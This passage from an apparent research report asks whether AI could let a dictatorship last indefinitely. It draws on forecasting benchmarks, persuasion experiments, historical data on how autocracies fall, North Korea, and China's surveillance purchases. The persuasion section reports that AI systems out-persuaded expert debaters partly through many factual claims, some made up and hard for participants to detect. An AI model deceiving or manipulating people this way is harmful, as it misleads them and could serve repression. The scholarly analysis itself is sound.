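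Charles's mother used feedback control. She hadn't predicted the problem, but she was close enough to see it and correct it. A government with good surveillance would be in a similar position, since it could record far more than a survey does and update its records daily. The Fragile Families results are therefore good evidence that nobody can predict which nine-year-olds will become rebels, but weak evidence about whether a government could spot a plot already under way.

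A government could also learn from many more people than the 2,121 families in the challenge's training data, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. *LifeSentence* (2026) cites life2vec, a Danish project that trained a model on the records of six million people. The project found that the order of events in people's lives helped to predict deaths and other outcomes. However, *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reports that births were hard to predict even with a detailed survey combined with records for a whole population.

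### AI against the best human forecasters

AI systems have been catching up quickly with the best human forecasters, at least on short questions. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test that uses only questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have read the answer. At the time, the best AI models did worse than superforecasters. Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported in February that people were still ahead. It projected that AI could overtake its general community by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

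In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled humans on ForecastBench, meaning that the institute found no statistically significant difference in their accuracy (Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026)). On 5 September an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth.

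These tests covered short periods. The Metaculus Cup runs for about four months, and ForecastBench was less than two years old when the institute announced parity, so it couldn't yet have scored forecasts of two years or more. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an edge when forecasting years ahead, though good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

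The comparisons with people are also rough. Metaculus Cup entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and *Telling the Future*, written by someone who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls such results "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that one Metaculus series offered only 48 questions for comparing AI with people, and that some benchmark questions were about chess ratings and podcast rankings. Even an AI that matched superforecasters would fail to predict some events. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that recent studies define that standard as the combined forecast of a group of experts, which is often wrong.

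AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can read. The same Preseen collaborator thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than a person's, but says it can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question, and for another it checked Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

A government could benefit from AI forecasting even if AI never became more accurate than a superforecaster. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast and takes ten minutes. No government could hire enough superforecasters to forecast unrest every day in each of 10,000 towns, but at $3 per forecast, AI could do it for about $11 million a year.

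Spending more on the AI itself may help less. Jeffrey Liang, who built the tournament's winning system, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million. Luck matters a good deal in a single tournament, but the result gives no sign that a large budget was decisive.

A ruler also needs answers to harder, conditional questions, such as what will happen if he arrests a union leader compared with what will happen if he doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think AI is still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters. Past records can also mislead.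 Governments tend to arrest union leaders when they already expect trouble, so arrests and unrest occur together even where the arrests prevented something worse.

The ruler must also think of the right question. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, says the most advanced systems can now come up with their own questions about the future and estimate the probability of each answer (Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*). This could help a government notice a threat that none of its officials had considered.

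AI systems now match superforecasters, which is compatible with both sides of the argument about diminishing returns to skill. If the best people are already close to the limit of what anyone can know about the next few months, AI should level off near their scores. If AI pulls well ahead, the best people were not close to that limit. The systems have been this good for only a few months, so it is too early to tell.

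### The test scores of politicians and chief executives

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that intelligence helps less the further ahead someone has to plan. Careful analysis beats simple rules of thumb by a wide margin over short periods, but uncertainty grows with time until the analysis does no better. They cite Tetlock's advice to concentrate on questions of moderate difficulty, where effort makes the most difference.

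They illustrate the point by comparing a company that has an AI chief executive with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They expect the first company to have little or no advantage. A ten-year strategy can't be tested in advance the way an engineering design can, and it depends on many people whose behavior is hard to predict.

The evidence comes from figures that Dal Bó and colleagues compiled from the Swedish army's entrance tests. The table's third column converts each average score into the share of men who would score lower, assuming a bell curve.

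| Occupation (Swedish men) | Average cognitive score, in standard deviations above the mean | Share of men scoring lower | Annual earnings, kronor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 66% | 675,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 73% | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 73% | 1,046,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 76% | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 80% | 1,926,000 |
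| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 82% | 568,000 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 | 82% | 513,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 84% | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 88% | 640,000 |

Politicians and chief executives earn more than the professionals but have lower average scores. Leaders clearly don't come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean, as Barak and Edelman argue they would if processing information were the key to leadership.

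The problem with this argument is that the figures show who gets each job, not how much better a cleverer person would do it. Medical schools choose students largely by their exam results, so doctors score well on tests, while voters and company boards look for other things. Barak and Edelman reply in a footnote that companies pay their chief executives so much that they would probably hire cleverer ones if it helped. That is reasonable for companies, but it doesn't apply to dictators, who usually get the job by winning a struggle for power.

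The table also contains some evidence against their claim. Chief executives of larger companies have higher average scores, even though these companies involve more people and probably longer plans.

Leaders' average cognitive score could also be this low because leadership needs many different qualities. Suppose leadership ability depends equally on twelve unrelated traits, including cognitive ability. Someone three standard deviations above the mean in overall leadership ability would then be, on average, only $3/\sqrt{12}\approx 0.87$ standard deviations above it in each trait. Chief executives of large companies have almost exactly this average cognitive score. Yet in this example cognitive ability matters as much as any other trait, and a leader with far more of it would be far better at the job.

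In a related objection, AI Impacts argues that a trade-off between intelligence and another useful quality, such as charisma, could explain the Swedish figures. It also argues that planning in a chaotic world still takes skill, because good rules of thumb are hard to find and apply. Further increases in intelligence still help, but each brings a smaller benefit than the last.

A small benefit from better strategic advice wouldn't make a regime permanent. If the advice cut a government's annual risk of falling by a tenth, from 2% to 1.8%, its half-life would rise from about 35 years to 38. A ruler also can't build up a small edge through repeated bets, as a trader can, because a single loss ends his rule. One of Preseen's developers seems to have turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months by betting repeatedly with a small edge.

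### AI against expert persuaders

Barak and Edelman also doubt that AI could become vastly better than people at manipulation. They point out that an adult's greater intelligence is of limited use in persuading a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy.

Researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities have since tested AI against people who are very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

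The elite debaters who served as human persuaders included four world champions. They chose the topics, received about eight hours' pay for research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for another eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Average change in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them |
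|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved opinions by about 13 or 14 points. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group that person came from. Human skill clearly helped, since champion debaters moved opinions nearly twice as far as ordinary people did. But coaching added so little that the improvement could have been due to chance.

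Hackenburg and his colleagues then made the AI write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The slower AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed, and across all the groups the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved. The claims didn't have to be true, and participants were almost unable to tell which persuaders were making things up.

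Tripling the number of claims gained the AI about 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. This suggests diminishing returns, since each further 2.6 points would require doubling the number of claims again.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average donation by 21p, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7p.

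Such results bear on AI Impacts' 2023 argument that chaos in the brain might set a fairly low limit on manipulation. A superintelligence that could simulate a person exactly could try thousands of messages on the simulation and send the one that worked best. If brains are too chaotic to simulate, it would have to rely on general rules about how people behave, as human persuaders do. AI Impacts proposed checking how well the most effective human brainwashing works, but hadn't done so.

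In text conversations, AI systems can evidently be more persuasive than the best human persuaders. The systems in the experiments did this without simulating anybody. They sent people many arguments, which works on average even if nobody can predict how a particular person will respond. The experiments therefore leave open whether chaos prevents more precise manipulation, but they show that a government wouldn't need such precision to influence the average citizen. The AI's influence still fell well short of mind control, since about half of the people who initially opposed the proposal still didn't support it after the conversation.

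### Opinions and loyalty

A ruler who depends on persuasion needs people to stay loyal for decades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. Among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who replied, typically ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also could no longer detect any effect on donations about four and a half months after the fourth experiment.

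If the effect faded at a steady rate, half of it would be gone in less than four months. A government could repeat the conversation several times a year, which would be easy if everyone used a state-approved AI assistant. Nobody knows whether the effects would build up or whether people would stop listening. Hackenburg and his colleagues list this as a question for future research.

A dictatorship would also differ from the experiments in ways that help the ruler. Participants could look up the other side of the argument afterwards, but a dictator can censor it. A small change in opinion may be enough to stop an uprising. In Granovetter's finely balanced crowd, where almost everyone ends up rioting, propaganda that raised the average threshold from 25% to 25.5% would stall the riot at about 4% of the crowd.

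Other differences make the ruler's task harder. The participants were paid volunteers discussing policy proposals with a stranger. A citizen knows who is behind the government's messages, and his view of the government may depend on what food costs or whether his brother is in prison. People also don't always act on their opinions, so someone who tells a chatbot that he supports the regime may still join a protest. He may also be hiding his real opinion, and such preference falsification would make it hard for the government to know whether its propaganda was working.

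These difficulties matter mainly to a ruler who still needs people to carry out his orders.

### What short experiments can say about superintelligence

A short experiment can show that people have not reached the limit of a skill. Hackenburg and his colleagues showed this for persuasion by text, and the Good Judgment Project showed it for most forecasters. Neither result shows how far away the limit is.

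The persuasion experiments also point to a limit that would apply to any intelligence, which is how fast people can read. Participants had to read about 1,900 words from the AI in 14 minutes while writing their own replies. Ten times as many claims in the same style would take more than an hour to read. A superintelligence therefore couldn't get much further by sending more text and would have to choose better arguments. Today's systems were no better than coached debaters at choosing arguments when they had to write at human speed. Later systems might be better, but the experiment gives no basis for estimating by how much.

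The Fragile Families results may also reflect a limit of this kind, since 160 teams using very different methods made similar errors. But the teams had data on only a couple of thousand families, and nobody knows how much of their error was irreducible.

No short experiment can show that a government would keep power permanently, because permanence depends on how often very rare failures occur. If there are no failures in $n$ trials, researchers can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about $3/n$. To show in this way that AI had cut a government's risk of falling to 0.01% a year, they would need 30,000 years of rule without a collapse, for example from 100 governments that each used AI and lasted 300 years.

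## The historical record of how dictatorships end

Geddes and colleagues recorded 4,587 country-years of autocracy between 1946 and 2010, counting each country once for every year an autocracy ruled it. None of these governments had capable AI, and none ruled the world. The record shows which dangers have ended regimes and how often, but deciding which of those dangers AI would remove requires a further argument.

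### How long regimes have lasted

The 280 regimes in the data all governed countries of more than a million people. Geddes and colleagues count a regime as ended when it loses a competitive election and lets the winner take office, when someone overthrows it and governs under different rules, or when its own rulers change who is eligible to lead. The median regime lasted 14 years, which would mean about a 5% chance of ending each year if the risk were constant.

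How long a dictatorship lasts depends heavily on its type. About 2% of monarchies fell each year, compared with about 13% of military regimes. Military regimes and personalist ones, in which one man controls policy and appointments, had a median life of only eight years. Some autocracies have therefore been more than six times as safe as others without any new technology. But the comparison makes monarchies look safer than they were, because the weaker ones had mostly gone within a few decades of the Second World War. It also makes military regimes look weaker than they were, because most of those that ended did so without force, often after the officers negotiated their exit. AI would not help a junta that wants to give up power. A ruler who means to stay forever has more in common with the personalist dictators, and force ended more than 80% of their regimes.

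More than half of the autocratic regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. A country typically stayed undemocratic for 23 to 28 years at a stretch, depending on how researchers define democracy, which is about twice as long as the typical autocratic regime lasted.

### Removal by insiders

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted how often popular uprisings bring down dictators. Between 1946 and 2008, 316 authoritarian leaders lost power by non-constitutional means, and he could establish the cause for 303 of them.

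| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepping down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls any removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. His figures leave out leaders who died naturally, lost an election or a vote of the ruling body, or handed power to an heir. They also count leaders rather than regimes, so the 68% is not the share of regimes that ended in a coup. The Soviet regime, for example, survived when Leonid Brezhnev and his allies removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

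Svolik argues that coups are common because no court can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies. The allies can stop him from taking more power only by threatening to remove him, and they have to judge in secret whether the threat would work. Sometimes a dictator wins several of these power struggles and becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat, whom his allies can no longer threaten. Stalin did this, as did Fidel Castro, who ruled Cuba for about half a century.

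An AI that spotted plots early could help a ruler become safe from his inner circle sooner, and an army of loyal machines might make him safe from it at once. The coup danger would then come from whoever could change the machines' orders. Some rulers have become safe from their inner circle without AI but still lost power in other ways. A stroke killed Stalin, foreign troops overthrew Saddam Hussein, and an uprising toppled Muammar Gaddafi.

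*After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) examines leaders, excluding monarchs, who had been in power for 20 years or more at some point between 1992 and 2019. Among those who left office, coups removed only 10%, revolts removed 24%, and 31% died in office. Leaders who had ruled for that long and were at least 65 spent a median of 30 years in power.

### Popular revolt

Revolts' share of all autocrats' exits has risen from 4% to 12% since the Cold War, according to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, while coups have fallen from as much as half of exits in the 1960s and 1970s to less than a tenth. Some of the rise in revolts is arithmetic, because when coups become rarer, every other kind of exit makes up a larger share. If coups fell from half of exits to a tenth, revolts rose from 8% to about 13% of the exits that weren't coups. So revolts probably did become more important,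 but by less than the rise from 4% to 12% suggests.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, attribute part of the change to the decline of military regimes, which fell from 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 to less than 10%. They also think coups became less common because Western powers' priorities changed after the Cold War. Svolik's 68% comes from a period that included the Cold War, so we can't assume it holds for other periods.

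The best-known study of mass movements is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants, that aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its full aim within a year of its peak and caused that outcome. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, and violent ones 26%.

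In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reports that nonviolent revolutions succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% of the time after 2010, when violent ones succeeded 8% of the time. Nonviolent campaigns also shrank, from an average peak of 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% in the 2010s. Chenoweth thinks that protesters came to rely too much on street demonstrations they could organise quickly online, and that governments learned to divide and outlast them.

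The falling success rate is some evidence that rulers can get better at surviving revolts, even without AI as good as today's. But more campaigns began in the 2010s than in any earlier decade, even as each became less likely to succeed. Chenoweth's success rate also leaves out campaigns that fear prevented from starting. AI could therefore make a regime safer by reducing the number of campaigns, even if the success rate stayed the same.

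Crowds rarely overthrow dictators by force. In December 1989, Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceauşescu, called a rally of about 100,000 people to condemn riots in another city, and the crowd turned on him. He offered higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests spread across the country, the army stopped using force against them, and soldiers arrested him within three days. Svolik opens his discussion of revolts with this case, in which the army's refusal to use force was decisive. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz likewise find that where long-serving rulers stayed in power until they died, the elite agreed on using repression. In Uzbekistan, for example, Islam Karimov's security forces obeyed when he ordered them to crush the Andijan protests in 2005, and he held office for another 11 years.

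Even a very large uprising can fail when the enforcers have no ties to the crowd. Chenoweth had found that almost no campaign failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. Bahrain's 2011 uprising drew a larger share than that and failed after Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent in forces to support the monarchy. If AI let a regime rely on its enforcers in every crisis, most of the ways in which crowds have won would disappear. Opponents would be left with sabotage, strikes by workers whom the regime still needs, and armed rebellion, all of which have usually been harder than mass protest.

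### Death, ageing and succession

Most dictatorships survive the ruler's death. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016) covers all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in power a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. When rulers left office in other ways, the figures were 43% and 32%.

That contrast makes a ruler's death look safer for the regime than it is, because a coup or revolt often itself ends the regime. A better comparison is with ordinary years. A regime with the median life of 14 years has a 95% chance of surviving any one year and a 78% chance of surviving any five. So a ruler's death seems to raise the risk in the following year, while the five-year survival rate is close to normal. That rate may still be lower than it would have been had the rulers lived, since rulers who die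 in office tend to be well entrenched. They had ruled for an average of 16 years, compared with seven for leaders who left in other ways.

When the leader died, the regime collapsed in 22% of highly personalised dictatorships, but in only 6% of those with a strong party or another established way of choosing a successor. If a ruler died in office every 30 years and nothing else threatened the regime, its half-life would be about 84 years at a 22% risk per death and about 340 years at 6%. Solving succession would therefore help a personal dictatorship much more than a disciplined party.

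*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compares successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. Chance often decides whether an attempt succeeds, so the two groups of countries should otherwise be similar. On average, countries moved towards democracy after an assassin killed an autocrat, and the change lasted. An autocrat's death can evidently matter a great deal when he and his allies haven't prepared for it.

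Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the long-term future, estimated that abolishing ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's rule. The gain is small because most dictators lose power long before old age could kill them. Geddes and colleagues put the yearly chance that a leader is ousted, excluding natural deaths and foreign invasions, at about 5% in monarchies and between 16% and 20% in military regimes. At those rates, a ruler who did not age would last an average of 20 years in a monarchy and five or six in a military regime.

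Ending ageing would help old, long-ruling dictators more than the average one. Among personalist leaders aged 65 or over who had ruled for at least 20 years, half died in office. Ending ageing would roughly double their expected remaining time in power, if their other risks stayed the same. If AI also prevented coups and popular uprisings, ageing would become the main obstacle to such a ruler staying in power indefinitely. Sandberg's figure of four years is therefore a good answer to fears about life extension by itself, but not to fears about life extension combined with AI.

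### Changes of mind at the top

The strongest case that succession matters is Bryan Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argues that war destroyed some totalitarian regimes and that new leaders softened the others. In a 2005 preview of the chapter, published on Econlib, he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to move towards a market economy.

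Caplan is describing a change in goals, which is consistent with the figures on rulers who die in office. The Communist Party has governed China since 1949, so Deng's reforms count as continuity in a data set of regimes, even though they reversed much of what Mao had fought for. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find some support for Caplan's view in recent cases, where repression tends to ease in the five years after a long-serving ruler leaves. They suggest that this may partly be a return to normal, because such rulers become more repressive towards the end.

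Successors don't always soften a regime. The Soviet Union loosened under Khrushchev, tightened under Brezhnev and loosened again under Mikhail Gorbachev. A regime that changes rulers often enough will probably eventually get one who dismantles the system, whether he intends to or not. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan quotes a reader who suggests why the first successor is so often milder. A dictator spends his career getting rid of anyone ruthless enough to replace him, so the people left when he dies are less ruthless. A family dynasty might avoid this, because a father can tolerate a brutal son.

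Caplan thinks leaders changed course mainly because they lost faith in the system. Senior officials could travel, and they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A government that ruled the whole world would not face this choice, because there would be no freer countries for its officials to see.

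Succession would no longer change a dictatorship's goals if the ruler never aged, or if aligned AI systems kept to his goals after his death, though a living ruler could still be persuaded by what he saw abroad. Of everything that has changed dictatorships, succession is what AI would alter most, because no earlier ruler could appoint a successor who was certain to share his goals.

### Economic failure and foreign defeat

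Svolik's table has no row for loss of belief or economic failure, which both work through other causes. Romanians had lived with severe shortages for nearly a decade before they turned on Ceauşescu, but the shortages alone had not removed him.

Researchers have also underestimated the effect of economic crises. Adam Przeworski and his co-authors concluded in *Democracy and Development* that crises don't destabilise dictatorships. But Geddes and colleagues explain that the book's data could show only whether a dictatorship had become a democracy. If a crisis led one set of generals to overthrow another, this was recorded as continued dictatorship.

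AI could help a ruler here by producing enough wealth to pay his supporters and feed everyone else. It could also make economic failure less dangerous to him, since machines, unlike people, don't desert when wages lose value. But a ruler who overrules good economic advice would still damage the economy, and a failing economy would leave him weaker than foreign rivals.

Foreign intervention removed only 16 of the 303 leaders in Svolik's data, but it mattered far more for totalitarian regimes, which come closest to the kind this report considers. 80,000 Hours lists Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, Imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia among the totalitarian regimes that fell to foreign armies. Three of those four fell before Svolik's data begin. His low figure also reflects a period when large-scale conquest had become rare, and nobody knows how long that will last.

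AI would protect a regime from foreign defeat only if it gave the regime a lasting military lead or a deterrent no rival could overcome, and rivals can build AI too.

### What removing a cause is worth

Suppose each cause of downfall adds its own yearly risk, so that the total hazard is $h=h_1+h_2+\cdots+h_k$. If a cause accounts for a share $s$ of all endings, removing it leaves a hazard of $(1-s)h$ and multiplies the expected survival time by

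$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

Removing a cause behind 68% of endings multiplies the average time in power by $1/0.32$, or about three. The next table shows the effect of removing Svolik's causes one after another. The last column starts from seven years, the average time autocratic leaders last before being ousted in one of the data sets that Geddes and her colleagues use. It ignores natural death and assumes that the other risks stay the same.

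| Causes removed so far | Exits left, of 303 | Survival multiplied by | Average time in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 303 | 1 | 7 years |
| Insiders | 98 | 3.1 | 22 years |
| Popular uprisings as well | 66 | 4.6 | 32 years |
| Public pressure to democratise as well | 36 | 8.4 | 59 years |
| Assassination as well | 16 | 19 | 133 years |

Eliminating a cause of losing power adds more years to a ruler's time in power if he has already eliminated other causes. Stopping insiders, who account for 68% of exits, adds 15 years. Stopping assassins, who account for only 7%, adds 74 years because it comes last. The gains keep growing until he reaches a cause he can't eliminate.

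The same calculation applies to regimes. If their median life is 14 years, removing 68% of the risk of losing power would raise it to about 44 years, and removing 99% would raise it to 1,400. A regime that lasted 1,400 years would outlast almost any state in history, but with 99% of the risk removed, the chance of reaching 10,000 years would still be less than 1%. Cutting the risk by a fixed percentage short of 100% would not make a regime permanent, because the risk would have to keep falling.

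The sum also wrongly assumes that the causes are independent. Generals often plot because the public is already angry. If AI stops the general, the anger remains and a revolt becomes more likely, so the ruler gains less than the table suggests. A lost war or a famine raises every risk at once, so a government may face a mutiny and a revolt at the same time.

The links between causes also help the ruler in some ways. Most successful revolts need soldiers who refuse to shoot, so an army that never refused would protect him from crowds as well as coups. Insiders, uprisings and public pressure together account for 267 of the 303 exits, or 88%. An army that always obeyed could therefore multiply his expected time in power by about eight, compared with three if we considered only coups.

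AI would also bring dangers that are absent from the data, such as a flaw shared by every machine in the army. If AI removed 99% of a 5% yearly risk but added a new yearly risk of 0.1%, the total would be 0.15% and the half-life about 460 years. Two-thirds of the remaining risk would then come from the AI, and the record since 1946 would provide no evidence of how large that part was.

### North Korea

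North Korea is the hardest case for anyone who expects every tyranny to fall soon. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, longer than the Communist Party governed the Soviet Union. The regime has survived a devastating war, the loss of Soviet subsidies, a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, and the deaths of two rulers. Experts have predicted its collapse so often that *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* cites reviews of the literature on the subject.

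The Kims have dealt with most of the causes of a dictatorship's collapse, mostly by old methods. They isolate the population, punish whole families for one member's offence, give the elite privileges it would lose if the regime fell, and set the security services to watch one another. According to *Evidence from North Korea*, which analysed 1,573 leadership events between 1994 and 2011, Kim Jong Il prepared for the succession after a stroke by building up a group of officials outside his inner circle. These officials owed their rise to the handover, so they had a reason to support his son.

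North Korea's regime has also had foreign help. Chinese troops rescued it in 1950, and trade with China has kept it going since. North Korea is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a regime can survive through control at home alone.

A regime with a 5% risk of ending each year has about a 2% chance of lasting 78 years, as North Korea's has. If all 280 regimes in the data had begun at least 78 years ago, about six would have lasted that long by luck. At the 2% yearly risk typical of monarchies, which North Korea's three-generation dynasty resembles, the chance is about 21%. A large enough group of dictatorships can therefore be expected to include a very old one, even if none of them has found a way to last.

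North Korea's 78 years of survival are also weak evidence about the next thousand. By the rule for trials without a failure, they support 95% confidence only that the yearly risk of collapse is below about 3.8%. Even this overstates the evidence, because people single out North Korea for having survived. Caplan (Econlib, 2012) separates durability from stability. The dynasty has clearly been durable, but it is much harder to tell whether it is stable, in the sense that it could withstand many different kinds of disturbance. It keeps such tight control that nobody, including the Kims, knows whether reforms would get out of hand and bring it down.

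North Korea's dictatorship has survived poverty, famine and the death of a ruler, which shows that these don't always end a dictatorship. It survived without AI, in one of the poorest countries in Asia. Anyone who thinks a far richer regime with far better surveillance would fall within a few decades needs to explain why North Korea's regime hasn't fallen.

### The published probabilities

A few people have tried to estimate the probability of very long-lasting totalitarianism. 80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses for roughly the next century: a 25% chance that technology makes permanent entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group then tries it, and a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. The result is about 0.3%.

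The organisation says it is "pretty uncertain about all of these numbers", and the answer is very sensitive to them. Doubling each guess gives 2.5%, and halving each gives 0.04%. Someone who agrees with MacAskill that the technology is fairly likely to exist this century might raise only the first guess, to 75%, which gives about 0.9%.

The last guess also requires the government to have a decisive advantage over its rivals. But the same 80,000 Hours profile describes a government entrenching itself in one large country without ever dominating the others, which would only take enough strength to deter an attack. So 0.3% is probably too low an estimate of the chance that some country ends up with a permanent dictatorship.

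Caplan gives a 5% chance that a lasting world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years, or about 0.5% per century if the risk is spread evenly. His estimate and the 80,000 Hours figure define the outcome differently and neither comes from data, so their similarity is little evidence that either is right.

His conditional estimates are more informative. With cheap genetic screening for personality, he would lower his estimate to 3% if parents were free to use it as they liked and raise it to 10% if governments regulated it heavily. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall over the next thousand years, and 25% if it falls to one. Because of that gap, his overall 5% depends mostly on whether a world government forms. If the risk is at least 0.1% in every other case, his numbers imply that the chance of a world government forming is at most about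 one in five.

The historical record somewhat supports the low figure, since foreign rivals defeated several totalitarian regimes and, according to Caplan, helped discredit others. It can't support or refute the 25% figure, because every government so far has had rivals.

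## What AI surveillance has done for existing regimes

The data on how dictatorships end stop around 2010, before any government had much AI. Since then several autocracies, especially China, have bought AI that recognises faces in the street and deletes posts online. These systems are far weaker than a superintelligence, but researchers can already study their effects on real regimes.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

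Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest. They used GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports, to identify 9,267 local protests, demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020. Among nearly three million government contracts, they found about 28,000 in which police and other security agencies hired facial-recognition companies. One contract, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

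Security agencies bought more AI after unrest. When a prefecture (the level of government below a province) had about 18 more unrest events in a quarter, an increase of one standard deviation, its agencies signed about 0.7 more AI contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7.

Places with more unrest buy more surveillance AI, which makes it hard to measure whether the AI works. A simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of unrest. To avoid this problem, Beraja and his colleagues used the weather. On days when people were protesting somewhere in China, weather such as thunder and rain in other prefectures influenced whether people there protested too. Police purchases don't affect the weather, so the researchers could compare how much the same weather raised unrest in places with more AI and places with less.

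In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favorable to protest led to about 17 more events per quarter. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI, the increase was 13, a reduction of about 25%. The reduction was at least 50% where agencies had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no detectable effect.

AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no detectable difference to unrest, so the result probably doesn't just reflect some prefectures being richer or better run. But the estimate is imprecise. With all the researchers' controls, the reduction is about 28%, and the data are consistent with anything from 2% to 54%. Prefectures also chose how much AI to buy, so relying on the weather removes only part of the possible bias. In average weather, prefectures with more AI and cameras had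 about five more unrest events a quarter, perhaps because they bought the equipment when unrest was already growing.

AI surveillance that cut the threat from the public by a quarter wouldn't make a regime permanent. In Svolik's data, popular uprisings and public pressure to democratise account for about a fifth of authoritarian leaders' exits. If AI prevented a quarter of those exits and the same proportions held for regimes, a regime's yearly risk of falling would drop by about 5%, which would add less than a year to the median regime's 14 years. Beraja and his colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI, and the Communist Party had already ruled for more than 60 years when the purchases of AI surveillance began.

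Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of their new recruits worked at desks. Whether AI saves money overall is less clear. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan ($199 billion, or about $140 per person) on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget. Nathan Law, a former Hong Kong legislator, expects this spending to become harder to sustain as the economy slows, because people still have to review what the AI flags. An automated state would no longer have to pay those reviewers.

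The purchases also led to better AI. In the two years after a company won its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Many of these were for ordinary commercial customers. The company also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and his colleagues suggest that a regime and its AI industry could strengthen each other for a long time. This is a small-scale version of MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", because each purchase helps pay for better tools of control. But a regime's foreign rivals can also buy the exported tools.

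### What censored people don't say

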